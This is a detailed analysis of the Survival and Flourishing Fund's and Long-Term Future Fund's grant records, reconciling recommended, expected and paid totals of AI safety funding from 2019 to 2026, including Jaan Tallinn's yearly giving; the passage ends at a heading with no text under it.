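# What the Survival and Flourishing Fund's and Long-Term Future Fund's grant reports show about yearly AI safety spending

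## The two funds and what their reports record

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) are philanthropic funds that have supported AI safety work, meaning research, policy work and training intended to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Both started with broader aims than AI. SFF's stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and its recipients include longevity and biosecurity groups. LTFF would consider almost anything that might improve humanity's long-run prospects, though in its last years it had turned mostly to AI risk. SFF dates from 2019 and is growing quickly. It expects to distribute $63.64 million in its 2026 Main Round alone. LTFF opened in 2017 and closed in 2026. EA Funds, the programme that housed it, counts more than 820 LTFF grants worth just under $35 million in total.

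Both funds publish itemised lists of grants that go back years, so an outsider can decide which grants count as AI safety and add them up by year. SFF keeps a single table on its website that runs from the third quarter of 2019 to 2026. Each row gives the round, the donor, the organisation, the amount, the charity that receives the money and the purpose. LTFF published payout reports, which list the grants of a stated period, and a public grants database. The lists mix different kinds of dollar figures, though. Some are amounts that evaluators recommended, some depend on conditions the recipient has yet to meet, and some are money the recipient has already received. The kind of figure depends on how each fund works.

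### Who decides and who pays

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund", mostly directs other people's money. It collects applications, organises their evaluation and passes the results to donors, whom it calls Funders. The chief Funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF began with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that had itself drawn on Tallinn's donations, and it keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (an account at a charity from which the holder recommends grants). SFF's table lists that account as the source of every grant in the two 2019 rounds. From 2020 the table names the donors, chiefly Tallinn, with smaller sums from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Tallinn was the only Funder in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him in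 2026, and many rows now list a separate amount for each man.

Most grants in SFF's list therefore come from Tallinn, on SFF's advice. A sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, handles a minority of the payments, including those of the Initiative Committee. This separate SFF body picks recipients without taking applications. The website's table includes the committee's grants, so its rows may not add up to the totals SFF announces for its rounds.

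LTFF pooled donations from the public and from large donors. A small group of fund managers, most of them part-time and employed elsewhere in the field, chose the grants, and the charity that hosted EA Funds paid them out. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *July 2021*, record $675,000 from Tallinn by way of SFF, so that money appears in both funds' lists. Open Philanthropy, the large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, covered operating costs at EA Funds. *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, by Caleb, Zach and Oscar, says that as of 2025 it did not fund the grants themselves. In 2023, however, Open Philanthropy had offered to match donations to LTFF, and EA Funds reported that December that donors had used up the whole $3.5 million in matching funds.

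The host's name has changed more than once. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organisation that promotes the use of evidence in deciding how to do good, founded EA Funds in 2017 and ran it until 2020. EA Funds then became a separate project under the same legal umbrella, which was also called the Centre for Effective Altruism until it became Effective Ventures in 2022. This is why SFF's table lists the Centre for Effective Altruism as the charity receiving Tallinn's $675,000. Effective Ventures later decided to wind down, and Caleb and colleagues set 1 July 2025 as the target date for EA Funds and CEA to leave it as one organisation, again called CEA. So "CEA" as the payer of an LTFF grant refers to a different organisation in 2019 than in late 2025. LTFF's money stayed separate throughout the move because donations to LTFF could pay only for its grants.

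Strictly speaking, LTFF's managers also only recommended grants. The host checked each recommendation for legal compliance and did its own due diligence before paying, and these checks mattered in practice. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's departing lead writes that grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy took disproportionate time and created legal risk for CEA, and that he had come to take those limits into account when deciding which grants to consider.

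### How SFF turns opinions into amounts

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed its method, the S-Process ("S" for "simulation"). Each Recommender (a person who evaluates applications in a round) gives every application a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do given the dollars the applicant already has. A typical curve starts high and falls to zero where more money would be useless. In the simulation, the Recommenders take turns allocating money, each placing the next slice where their own curve is highest after accounting for what the others have already given. The Funder also evaluates the Recommenders with curves, which determine how much money each Recommender allocates. Recommenders revise their curves as they talk to one another. At the end, the Funder can adjust the amounts by hand.

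Recommenders don't vote, so strong support from one of them can be enough for an organisation to be recommended for a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) splits each amount by the group of Recommenders behind it. Twelve Recommenders took part that year, six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness tracks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, received $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the Freedom group, $46,000 from the Main group and nothing from the Fairness group. SFF warns that its recommendations do not represent the average opinion of the group. They also don't represent all of a Funder's giving, since Funders can make grants that the process did not endorse.

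### One recipient, two routes

Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that builds and maintains websites for people new to AI safety, has received support through both funds.

The group asked LTFF for a year's stipend for 1.25 full-time posts, plus money for software and web domains. The fund manager leading on the application strongly favoured it, but two others studied it in detail and did not think it met the fund's bar. According to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), these two worried that the group was spreading itself thin over about 15 projects, and that newcomers who discovered the field through mediocre websites might think less of the field. Habryka, an LTFF manager who had also helped design the S-Process, was not excited by any single project but had heard from many people whom the group had helped. The managers voted and the grant passed. LTFF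 leaned towards funding when one manager was very keen and the rest were neutral, an approach similar in spirit to the S-Process. The $99,330 went to the group's fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, a charity that receives and administers money for projects without charitable status.

The public payout report lists eleven months of grants under a single payout date, 1 April 2024. That date labels the batch and does not show when Ashgro received the money, so sorting grants by it could put some in the wrong calendar year.

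SFF's process is longer and includes an extra payment. Applicants use one form to apply to the main round and to request a Speculation Grant, a smaller and faster grant made before the round ends. As of February 2025, about 40 people, called Speculators, had budgets for these grants totaling roughly $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. If a Speculator approves a request, the applicant usually receives the money within a month and is guaranteed a place in the round. SFF says that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had a Speculator's approval. The round takes six to eight months, and the remaining money is paid after the results are announced.

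In the 2025 round, Alignment Ecosystem Development received a Speculation Grant of $10,000 and then a recommendation for $91,000, again with Ashgro as the receiving charity. The Speculation Grant counts towards the recommendation, so $81,000 remained to be granted when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published the list. SFF cautions that some recommendations may never become grants if Tallinn finds them too difficult or time-consuming to complete.

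The main difference between the two sets of records is that SFF publishes its figures before most of the money is paid out, while LTFF published its figures afterward.

### When the early grant turns out larger

Speculators act before the Recommenders have finished, so they sometimes give more than the round would have. SFF intends the recipient to get the larger of the Speculation Grant and the round's recommendation. If the recommendation is larger, SFF deducts the Speculation Grant from it and pays the difference. Otherwise, the Speculation Grant replaces the recommendation and the recipient gets nothing further.

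The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, shows the second case. In 2025 SFF recommended $289,000 for it, but Speculators had already granted $433,911. The Center keeps the $433,911, and $144,911 of that counts as excess. Six other recipients on the 2025 list were in the same position:

| Recipient, 2025 round | Recommendation | Speculation Grant | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $85,000 | $235,000 | $150,000 |
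| Center for AI Safety | $289,000 | $433,911 | $144,911 |
| Secure AI Project | $383,000 | $520,000 | $137,000 |
| The Vitalism Charity Project | $220,000 | $340,000 | $120,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $60,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $210,000 | $8,000 |

The excesses add up to $589,911, which matches the $0.59 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports for the whole round. This is some evidence that the rule works as stated.

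SFF prints the Speculation Grant in brackets beneath the recommendation, so a reader could mistake the two for separate gifts and wrongly conclude that the Center for AI Safety received $722,911. The Speculation Grants on the whole list total about $7.67 million, and adding them to the recommendations would give a round of $42 million, which is about $7.1 million too much.

### Three kinds of total

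The recommended total is the sum of the grants that the evaluators and the Funder settled on, before anyone confirms a payment. It was $34.33 million for SFF's 2025 round.

SFF itself reports the expected total, which it calls the "total expected to be distributed". It is the recommended total plus the excess just described, and for 2025 it was $34.92 million. Although the excess has already gone out, the total is still a forecast. It assumes that every recommendation goes through, and it includes Matching Pledges, which SFF pays only as the recipient raises money from other donors by a deadline.

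The paid total is money that has reached recipients. SFF's announcement doesn't list one, but adding the $6.15 million in Speculation Grants that counted towards recommendations to the $0.59 million of excess gives $6.74 million as of the day of publication, or 19% of the expected total. LTFF reported paid totals. Zhang and colleagues give $6,290,550 recommended and $5,363,105 paid for the eleven months they cover, a gap of nearly 15%. They count 159 accepted applications and 141 grants paid out, and do not explain what happened to the rest.

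The funds' own labels don't reliably distinguish money recommended from money paid. In the report by Zhang and colleagues, the headline "total grants" is the amount paid. The previous report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), has a headline total of $12.6 million, which matches neither the $13.0 million recommended nor the $12.16 million paid that its text gives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes totals up to the first half of 2023 as funding "distributed" and later totals as funding "expected to be distributed". SFF now pays most of the money after it announces the results. If it also did so in the earlier rounds, the totals labelled "distributed" are probably also closer to recommendations than to payments.

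SFF also publishes amounts that don't belong in any of these totals. After the 2025 round, it released *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists what the Recommenders would have liked to see funded beyond the level that Tallinn provided. The list invites other donors to contribute, so adding its amounts to the round's total would count money that nobody had promised.

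LTFF's lists instead understate its spending. In the eleven months to March 2024, 25 grantees who received a total of $790,251 asked the fund to withhold their names, though their grants still appear in its list. Another 13, who received $529,819, asked it to leave their grants out of the public reports. The public entries for that period therefore probably add up to less than the fund's own paid total, perhaps by a tenth.

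## Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds from 2019 to 2023

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced nine rounds totaling $87.2 million between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023. Almost half of that total is from 2023. The figures below come from SFF's announcements page, which also lists SFF's earlier estimate for each round. Q4 means the fourth quarter of a year, and H1 and H2 mean its first and second halves.

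| Round | SFF's estimate | Announced total | Sum for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | $1M to $2M | $2.01M | $2.01M |
| 2020-H1 | $0.8M to $1.5M | $1.82M | |
| 2020-H2 | $2.5M to $3M | $3.625M | $5.445M |
| 2021-H1 | $9M to $10M | $9.756M | |
| 2021-H2 | $8M to $12M | $9.609M | $19.365M |
| 2022-H1 | $5M to $10M | $8.063M | |
| 2022-H2 | $8M | $10M | $18.063M |
| 2023-H1 | $10M | $21M | |
| 2023-H2 | $9M to $21M | $21.29M | $42.29M |

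Six of the nine totals were above the top of SFF's estimate, and the total for the first round of 2023 was more than twice the top of its estimate. Using the estimates in place of the totals would therefore usually give too low a figure.

In the yearly sums, each round counts toward the year in its name. A grant from the 2019-Q4 round may well have reached its recipient in 2020, but the announcements don't give payment dates.

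### A round without an announcement

The announcements page starts with 2019-Q4, but SFF had already made grants that year. The cumulative list on SFF's website has six rows for 2019-Q3. The largest are $280,000 for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, and $260,000 for the online forum LessWrong. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, received $130,000. The six rows add up to $880,000, all from SFF's own donor-advised fund. Including them raises the 2019 total to $2.89 million, 44% more than the announced figure.

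Even that may be too low. The cumulative list omits all of Jaan Tallinn's 2019-Q4 grants, which added up to more than SFF's own. If he also gave in the third quarter, the list could be missing those grants too, and there is no announcement to check it against.

SFF was itself a Funder in these early rounds. It contributed $920,000 in 2019-Q4 and $650,000 in each round of 2020, while Tallinn and, from 2020, Jed McCaleb supplied the rest. With the 2019-Q3 grants, SFF's contributions total $3.1 million, well above the roughly $2 million that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative initially gave it. Unless many of these grants fell through, SFF must have received more money. A total across several funders that includes both the Initiative's grant to SFF and SFF's first grants to others would count largely the same dollars twice.

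SFF's own share of the funding fell from 46% in the 2019-Q4 round to 18% in 2020-H2. From 2021, its account no longer appears as a source, and outside donors funded the rounds instead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists three Funders: Tallinn, McCaleb and The Casey and Family Foundation. The cumulative list shows that Tallinn supplied 92% of that round and is the source for every row in 2022 and the first half of 2023.

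### What "distributed" meant

SFF changed its wording from "distributed" to "expected to be distributed" with the 2023-H2 total. The early announcements show that this was not a change from counting payments to counting promises.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists 29 grants totalling exactly $2.01 million, the amount that SFF elsewhere calls "distributed". SFF warns in the announcement that some of these grants "might not happen" if the Funders find them too difficult or time-consuming to finalise, so the $2.01 million is a total of recommended grants, not completed payments. SFF's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) repeats the warning, and its 28 grants add up to exactly the $1.82 million announced.

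The 29 grants listed for the next round in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) add up to $3.605 million, $20,000 less than the announced total. SFF doesn't explain the gap. A small grant may have been dropped from the table later, or the total may have been added up wrongly. Two of the grants, $151,000 from Tallinn and $144,000 from McCaleb, are to the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, for "Conditional support". About 8% of the money that SFF calls "distributed" therefore depended on a condition, which SFF doesn't give.

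The evidence for 2021 is less direct. SFF describes its cumulative list as grants it has "recommended", and the rows for each 2021 round add up to that round's announced total, to the nearest thousand dollars. The announced totals could still be records of payment if every grant was paid at exactly the recommended amount, but it is simpler to suppose that SFF added up its recommendations.

SFF also used the word "distributed" for future grants. Its *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) estimated that about $8 million would be "distributed" in a round whose applications were not yet due. The published results, *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), referred to the amount a recipient was "meant to" get after SFF deducted any earlier Speculation Grant, and said that more grants might appear as SFF confirmed their details.

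LTFF received exactly the $675,000 that SFF had recommended for it in 2021-H1, according to Bergal and colleagues, and most of the other recommended grants were probably paid too. But the totals from before late 2023 are no more reliable as records of payment than the later ones, and the new wording seems to be a more careful label for much the same kind of number.

The early totals can also omit money that reached recipients. In 2019-Q4 and 2020-H2, any Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. The Funder could still make the grant, but it would not appear in the round's table. The 2020-H1 Recommenders had voted unanimously to remove the veto, but it returned in 2020-H2. SFF promised to publish its own unendorsed grants on its website, outside the S-Process lists, but made no such promise about grants by Tallinn or McCaleb. By late 2022, SFF instead marked a grant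 with an asterisk for each Recommender who wished to disown it publicly.

### The three totals of 2023-H2

The second half of 2023 is the hardest round to read. The announcement by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) builds up its total in steps:

| Step | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by SFF's own S-Process | $9.16M | $9.16M |
| Recommended by Lightspeed Grants | $9.62M | $18.78M |
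| Already granted in excess of recommendations | $2.51M | $21.29M |

The $18.78 million is the recommended total and the $21.29 million is the expected total. SFF had estimated $9 million to $21 million, so the round finished above that range if Lightspeed is counted and near the bottom if it isn't. SFF reports both comparisons.

Lightspeed Grants was a separate grant programme with its own Recommenders. It ran at the same time as SFF's round and drew similar applicants, and Tallinn was the largest Funder of both. He asked SFF to include Lightspeed's grants in its announcement, and SFF put the two sets of amounts side by side to show the combined sums.

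Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF then took them into account to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. In some rows, SFF's recommendation brought a recipient's total to a round number. For the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, Lightspeed recommended $22,125 and SFF's process recommended $397,875, for a total of $420,000.

SFF's own figure is low partly because Lightspeed had already funded some of the same applicants, which is a good reason to keep Lightspeed in the total. Without it, Tallinn would seem to have cut his giving by more than half within a year, although much of the money had moved to another process.

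On the other hand, only 11 of the 95 Lightspeed recipients also got a recommendation from SFF's S-Process. People outside SFF's round chose the other 84, so the combined total is a poor measure of what SFF's Recommenders chose to support. The announced totals rise by 134% from 2022 to 2023, but the rise is 67% if one counts only the S-Process recommendations for the second half of 2023.

### Lightspeed's two tranches

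Lightspeed made its grants in two tranches. SFF's table lists each recipient's whole Lightspeed grant, followed by the first tranche in brackets; the second tranche is the difference. Across all 95 rows, the first tranche totals $5.67 million and the second $3.95 million. Seventeen recipients had their whole grant in the first tranche, 27 in the second, and 51 had some in each. SFF describes the first tranche as "awarded", which sounds firmer than "recommended". It gives no dates for either tranche.

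The tranches matter because, in this round, a larger Speculation Grant replaced both the S-Process recommendation and the second Lightspeed tranche, but not the first. Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, had a Lightspeed grant of $493,000, with $438,000 in the first tranche and $55,000 in the second. The S-Process recommended nothing further, but Orthogonal already had a Speculation Grant of $275,000, which replaced the second tranche. Orthogonal's total was therefore $713,000, the Speculation Grant plus the first tranche. Adding every figure in the row would give $1,206,000.

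Three other recipients were in the same position, and the four second tranches add up to $450,943. SFF counts this money under Lightspeed in the recommended total, but under SFF or its sister company in the expected total, because one of them had made the Speculation Grant. This doesn't affect the combined figure, but a breakdown by source would differ between the two totals.

SFF's announcement gives only a short label for nearly half of Lightspeed's money. This money is spread across 68 rows, worth $4.68 million, that list both the receiving charity and the purpose as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". None of these 68 recipients got anything from SFF's own process, which is probably why SFF left the details for Lightspeed to publish. Many of the labels join a surname to a topic, such as "Carey AI Safety Research" ($191,000) or "Marks Runway Crowdfunding" ($13,300), so the recipients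 are likely to be individuals or small projects.

### Where the excess came from

The last step, $2.51 million, comes from early grants that were larger than the recommendations they replaced. The table's rows add up to SFF's figure. In the table, "recommendation replaced" means Tallinn's S-Process recommendation plus any second Lightspeed tranche.

| Recipient, 2023-H2 | Recommendation replaced | Early grant | Excess |
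|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Tegmark group) | $223,000 | $1,000,000 | $777,000 |
| SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program | $345,818 | $885,000 | $539,182 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $60,000 | $577,000 | $517,000 |
| Orthogonal | $55,000 | $275,000 | $220,000 |
| Wytham Abbey | $76,000 | $275,000 | $199,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $420,000 | $600,000 | $180,000 |
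| Topos Institute | $4,000 | $70,000 | $66,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $1,000 | $13,645 | $12,645 |

Seven of the early grants are Speculation Grants. The exception is the largest, $1,000,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Tallinn made on his own before the round was over. The later S-Process recommendation for the group was $223,000, and SFF's table shows both numbers in one cell, with the million in brackets. The group is meant to get $1,000,000 altogether, so the expected total includes the full million, while the recommended total includes only the $223,000. Tallinn's decision accounts for 31% of the $2.51 million excess, so the excess does not measure how far Speculators overshot.

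The Future of Life Institute's column adds a second donor. The Institute had received $640,000 through SFF's rounds in 2019 and 2020, and in this round it was a Funder. It supported four organisations:

- $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank
- $365,000 for The Future Society
- $252,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab
- $162,000 for AI Impacts

That makes $1.548 million. The table lists Tallinn as the source of the rest of the expected $21.29 million, whether it went through Lightspeed, SFF or the sister company. Even if every grant was made, his own giving was therefore about $19.7 million, less than the full total.

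SFF evidently did not count Speculation Grants against the Institute's money. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had a Speculation Grant of $577,000, which was more than Tallinn's $60,000 recommendation but less than the Institute's $769,000. There would have been no excess if SFF had compared the grant with both recommendations together. The excess adds up to $2.51 million only if the grant is compared with Tallinn's recommendation alone. On that reading, the Centre should receive $1,572,500: the Institute's $769,000, the Speculation Grant, and $226,500 from Lightspeed's first tranche.

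The early grants suggest that roughly 22% of the expected total, or $4.70 million, had been paid by the time SFF published its results. This counts the $3.70 million of Speculation Grants in the table and Tallinn's grant to MIT. If Lightspeed had already paid its first tranche, the share would be 49%.

### The cumulative list against the announcements

SFF's cumulative list puts every round in one table and so could supply a yearly series, but its sums often differ from the announced totals.

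| Round | Announced total | Sum of the cumulative list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | none | $0.880M | +$0.880M |
| 2019-Q4 | $2.01M | $0.920M | −$1.090M |
| 2020-H1 | $1.82M | $1.820M | 0 |
| 2020-H2 | $3.625M | $3.605M | −$0.020M |
| 2021-H1 | $9.756M | $9.756M | 0 |
| 2021-H2 | $9.609M | $9.609M | 0 |
| 2022-H1 | $8.063M | $8.723M | +$0.660M |
| 2022-H2 | $10M | $9.499M | −$0.501M |
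| 2023-H1 | $21M | $20.081M | −$0.919M |
| 2023-H2 | $21.29M | $11.156M | −$10.134M |
| All rounds | $87.17M | $76.05M | −$11.12M |

The two sources differ for 2019-Q4 because the original announcement includes 14 grants from SFF and 15 from Tallinn, while the cumulative list includes only SFF's. That omission is also why the list seems to show SFF as the only donor in 2019.

The cumulative list's total for 2022-H1 is larger than the announced total, and the order of the rows may explain part of the difference. The rows run from the largest grant down to one of $15,000, followed by six more that break the order, starting with $80,000 for the Foresight Institute. These six look like late additions. They add up to $183,000, which would leave $477,000 of the difference unexplained. Speculation Grants don't obviously explain the rest. For example, the round's announcement shows a Speculation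 Grant of $340,000 in brackets beside the $582,000 recommended for the Language Model Safety Fund, and the cumulative list has the same $582,000.

For the next two rounds, SFF gives its totals only in whole millions. Rounding might turn $9.499 million into $10 million, if someone first rounded it to $9.5 million. But it can't turn $20.08 million into $21 million, so the 2023-H1 total must include at least $0.4 million that the list lacks. The difference could plausibly be excess Speculation Grants, which the list leaves out in 2023-H2. *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*, a forum copy of the 2023-H1 table, shows several Speculation Grants in brackets. It is unclear whether any of them exceeded its recommendation by enough to explain the difference.

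FAR AI, a technical AI safety organisation, appears twice in the 2023-H1 rows, with $2,028,000 and $1,063,000. Both rows list the same charity and purpose, and they could be mistaken for a duplicate and its correction. Deleting the smaller one would widen the gap with the announced total to almost $2 million, so both are probably real.

Most of the overall difference comes from 2023-H2, where the announcement has 118 rows and the cumulative list has 47. The list leaves out three things:

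- the $2.51 million of excess
- the 68 Lightspeed rows without a named charity, worth $4.68 million
- the first Lightspeed tranche for all other recipients, worth $2.95 million

Subtracting these from the expected total leaves $11.16 million, which matches the list to within rounding. This remainder consists of SFF's own recommendations and the second Lightspeed tranche for recipients whose details SFF had. SFF doesn't explain this choice. Perhaps it handled the second tranche together with its own grants and considered the first Lightspeed's responsibility.

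The list is misleading about individual recipients in that round. It shows $55,000 for Orthogonal, which should have received $713,000, and $223,000 for the MIT group that was to get $1 million. It shows $345,000 for the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which trains new alignment researchers and had a Speculation Grant of $885,000. It also omits three organisations whose whole grant was in Lightspeed's first tranche, including the Campaign for Responsible AI, which was granted $250,000.

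Either the announcements or the cumulative list can be used for 2020 and 2021. For 2019, the best available figure is $2.89 million, which is the announced total plus the 2019-Q3 rows. The two sources' totals for 2022 differ by less than 1%, but only because the differences in that year's two rounds nearly cancel. For 2023, the cumulative list totals $31.2 million, 26% less than the announced $42.29 million. The announcements are the better guide to what the Funders intended to give that year.

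## The 2024 rounds and what Jaan Tallinn says he paid

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced a main round of $19.86 million and a $4.1 million round for research on AI chips. The two rounds total about $23.96 million, 43% less than SFF announced for 2023. Jaan Tallinn supplied most of this money, but he says his giving rose that year, to $51 million. The drop and the rise can both be true because more than half of what Tallinn gave in 2024 falls outside the announced totals.

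### The main round

SFF ran a single main round in 2024, where 2023 had two. Tallinn was the only Funder, and the Recommenders worked in three tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) splits the money as follows:

| Part of the 2024 main round | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recommended, already paid as Speculation Grants | $3.99M |
| Recommended, still to be paid | $15.02M |
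| **Recommended total** | **$19.01M** |
| Speculation Grants in excess of recommendations | $0.85M |
| **Expected total** | **$19.86M** |

The 80 rows of SFF's table add up to the recommended total. Recipients had received $4.84 million, or 24% of the expected total, by the time SFF published the results. Almost a quarter of the $4.84 million was one Speculation Grant of $1.12 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

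Most of the other early grants were small. Of the 71 Speculation Grants in the table, 42 were for $20,000 or less. The round's rules probably explain this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) required applicants for the first time to request a Speculation Grant, and guaranteed an evaluation only to those who received one. A Speculator could therefore give an applicant $10,000 to secure an evaluation and leave the main funding decision to the Recommenders.

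The excess comes from seven recipients. The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University accounts for over half of it, $448,000, because it had a Speculation Grant of $480,000 but the round recommended only $32,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute accounts for another $207,000, and the other five for about $192,000 combined.

SFF treats these seven differently in its cumulative list depending on the year. For 2024 the list shows the larger Speculation Grant, so the lab appears with $480,000 and the round's rows add up to the expected total. For 2025 it shows the recommendation, so the Center for AI Safety appears with $289,000 rather than its larger Speculation Grant. Adding up the list by year therefore gives an expected total for 2024 but something closer to a recommended total for 2025.

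The round also doesn't match the calendar year. SFF planned to announce the results in September or October 2024 and to pay within three weeks to three months, so some payments could easily have been made in 2025. SFF also settled Speculation Grants made after 17 July 2024 in the following round, so a grant paid in autumn 2024 would appear in the 2025 announcement.

### The round on chip hardware

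The smaller round funded work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are proposed devices, built into or around an AI chip, that could check how someone is using the chip and enforce agreed limits on that use. They would have to resist tampering by the chip's owner and be "flexible", meaning that their rules could be changed later. SFF asked for proposals to develop the technology further and estimated that it would distribute $1 million to $4 million.

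Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson paid for the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists their amounts separately.

| Recipient | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Borgeson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | | $135,000 |
| Earendil (security layers) | $682,000 | | $96,000 |
| Earendil (standards infrastructure) | $547,000 | | $17,000 |
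| TamperSec | $376,000 | | $85,000 |
| University of Southern California | | $493,000 | $19,000 |
| Oregon State University | | $254,000 | $17,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | | $209,000 | $24,000 |
| Mila | | $23,000 | $6,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | | $21,000 | $1,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** |

All of Tallinn's money went to companies and all of the Institute's went to universities and non-profits, while Borgeson contributed to every grant. The Institute's share totals exactly $1 million and Borgeson's exactly $400,000, so each probably set a budget in advance.

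Only about two thirds of the $4.1 million is Tallinn's, so the full amount is the wrong figure to compare with his own account. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* also mentions its part in the SFF round, so a total across several funders could count the Institute's $1 million twice, once under SFF and once under the Institute.

### The Initiative Committee

SFF's other new channel in 2024, the Initiative Committee, was much larger than the hardware round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, the committee hosts discussions between Tallinn, the SFF advisors Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters at a time, who can approve or reject each grant. Tallinn and Critch wrote its priorities. The committee looks for people who could advance those priorities and offers them money for their general work or for a project the committee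 proposes. It publishes an email address but warns that it will not normally reply.

The committee's list for 2024 has 28 grants totaling $16.61 million. The announced totals don't include these grants, since the main round and the hardware round add up to their announced totals without them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduces the committee on its announcements page but doesn't say how much it gave. The cumulative list does include the committee's grants, so its 2024 rows come to $40.57 million, compared with $23.96 million announced. This makes the cumulative list a better guide to SFF's activity than the announced totals for 2024, though it was a worse one for 2023.

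The largest committee grant, $4 million, went to Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. Four grants worth $900,000 paid for prototypes of flexHEGs or similar devices, which brings SFF's listed support for that work in 2024 to about $5 million. Several organisations received money from both the committee and the main round:

| Recipient, 2024 | Main round | Initiative Committee | Sum |
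|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,621,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $1,300,000 | $2,446,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $513,500 | $1,920,000 | $2,433,500 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $522,000 | $700,000 | $1,222,000 |
| Topos Institute | $213,000 | $400,000 | $613,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $300,000 | $442,000 |

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, got almost four times as much from the committee as from the round. The round's announcement therefore leaves out most of Tallinn's support for Lightcone.

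Two rows in the committee's figures are identical, each showing $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros with the same receiving charity and purpose. They could be two instalments, or one grant entered twice, which would lower the total to $16.51 million. SFF describes the committee's grants as "made" on the committee's page but "recommended" in the cumulative list, and it doesn't separate paid from unpaid amounts. The cumulative list shows no committee grants for 2025 or 2026. The committee may have made none, but SFF warns that recent grants may be missing.

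### Tallinn's yearly figures

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn committed to giving, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Every spring he posted an overview on LessWrong saying how much he had given and whether it met the pledge. The right-hand column below shows SFF's announced rounds for comparison. It includes money from other Funders and leaves out the Initiative Committee.

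| Year | Tallinn's figure | His minimum | SFF's announced rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.3M | about half his figure | $5.445M |
| 2021 | $22M | $14.4M | $19.365M |
| 2022 | $23M | $19.9M | $18.063M |
| 2023 | $44M | $23.8M | $42.29M |
| 2024 | $51M | $42M | $23.96M |
| 2025 | no yearly figure by early 2026 | pledge ended | $34.92M |

The $51 million for 2024 comes from *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025). That post ended his series of pledge reports, and as of February 2026 he had not published one for 2025. In the 2024 overview, he does report giving more than $4 million in the first quarter of 2025 and pledging at least $10 million to that year's SFF round. SFF later announced a round of more than three times that amount, with Tallinn as its only Funder.

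Tallinn's figure for 2020 is lower than SFF's because Jed McCaleb and SFF's own account paid for part of the rounds. Consistent with this, Tallinn says in *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* that most of his $4.3 million went through SFF's rounds.

The two series then stay fairly close through 2023, when Tallinn's part of SFF's announced rounds was about $40.7 million, more than 90% of what he says he gave that year. In 2024 his part was $22.6 million, or 44% of what he says he gave. Someone reading only the announcements would conclude that he had cut back sharply.

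### What he counts

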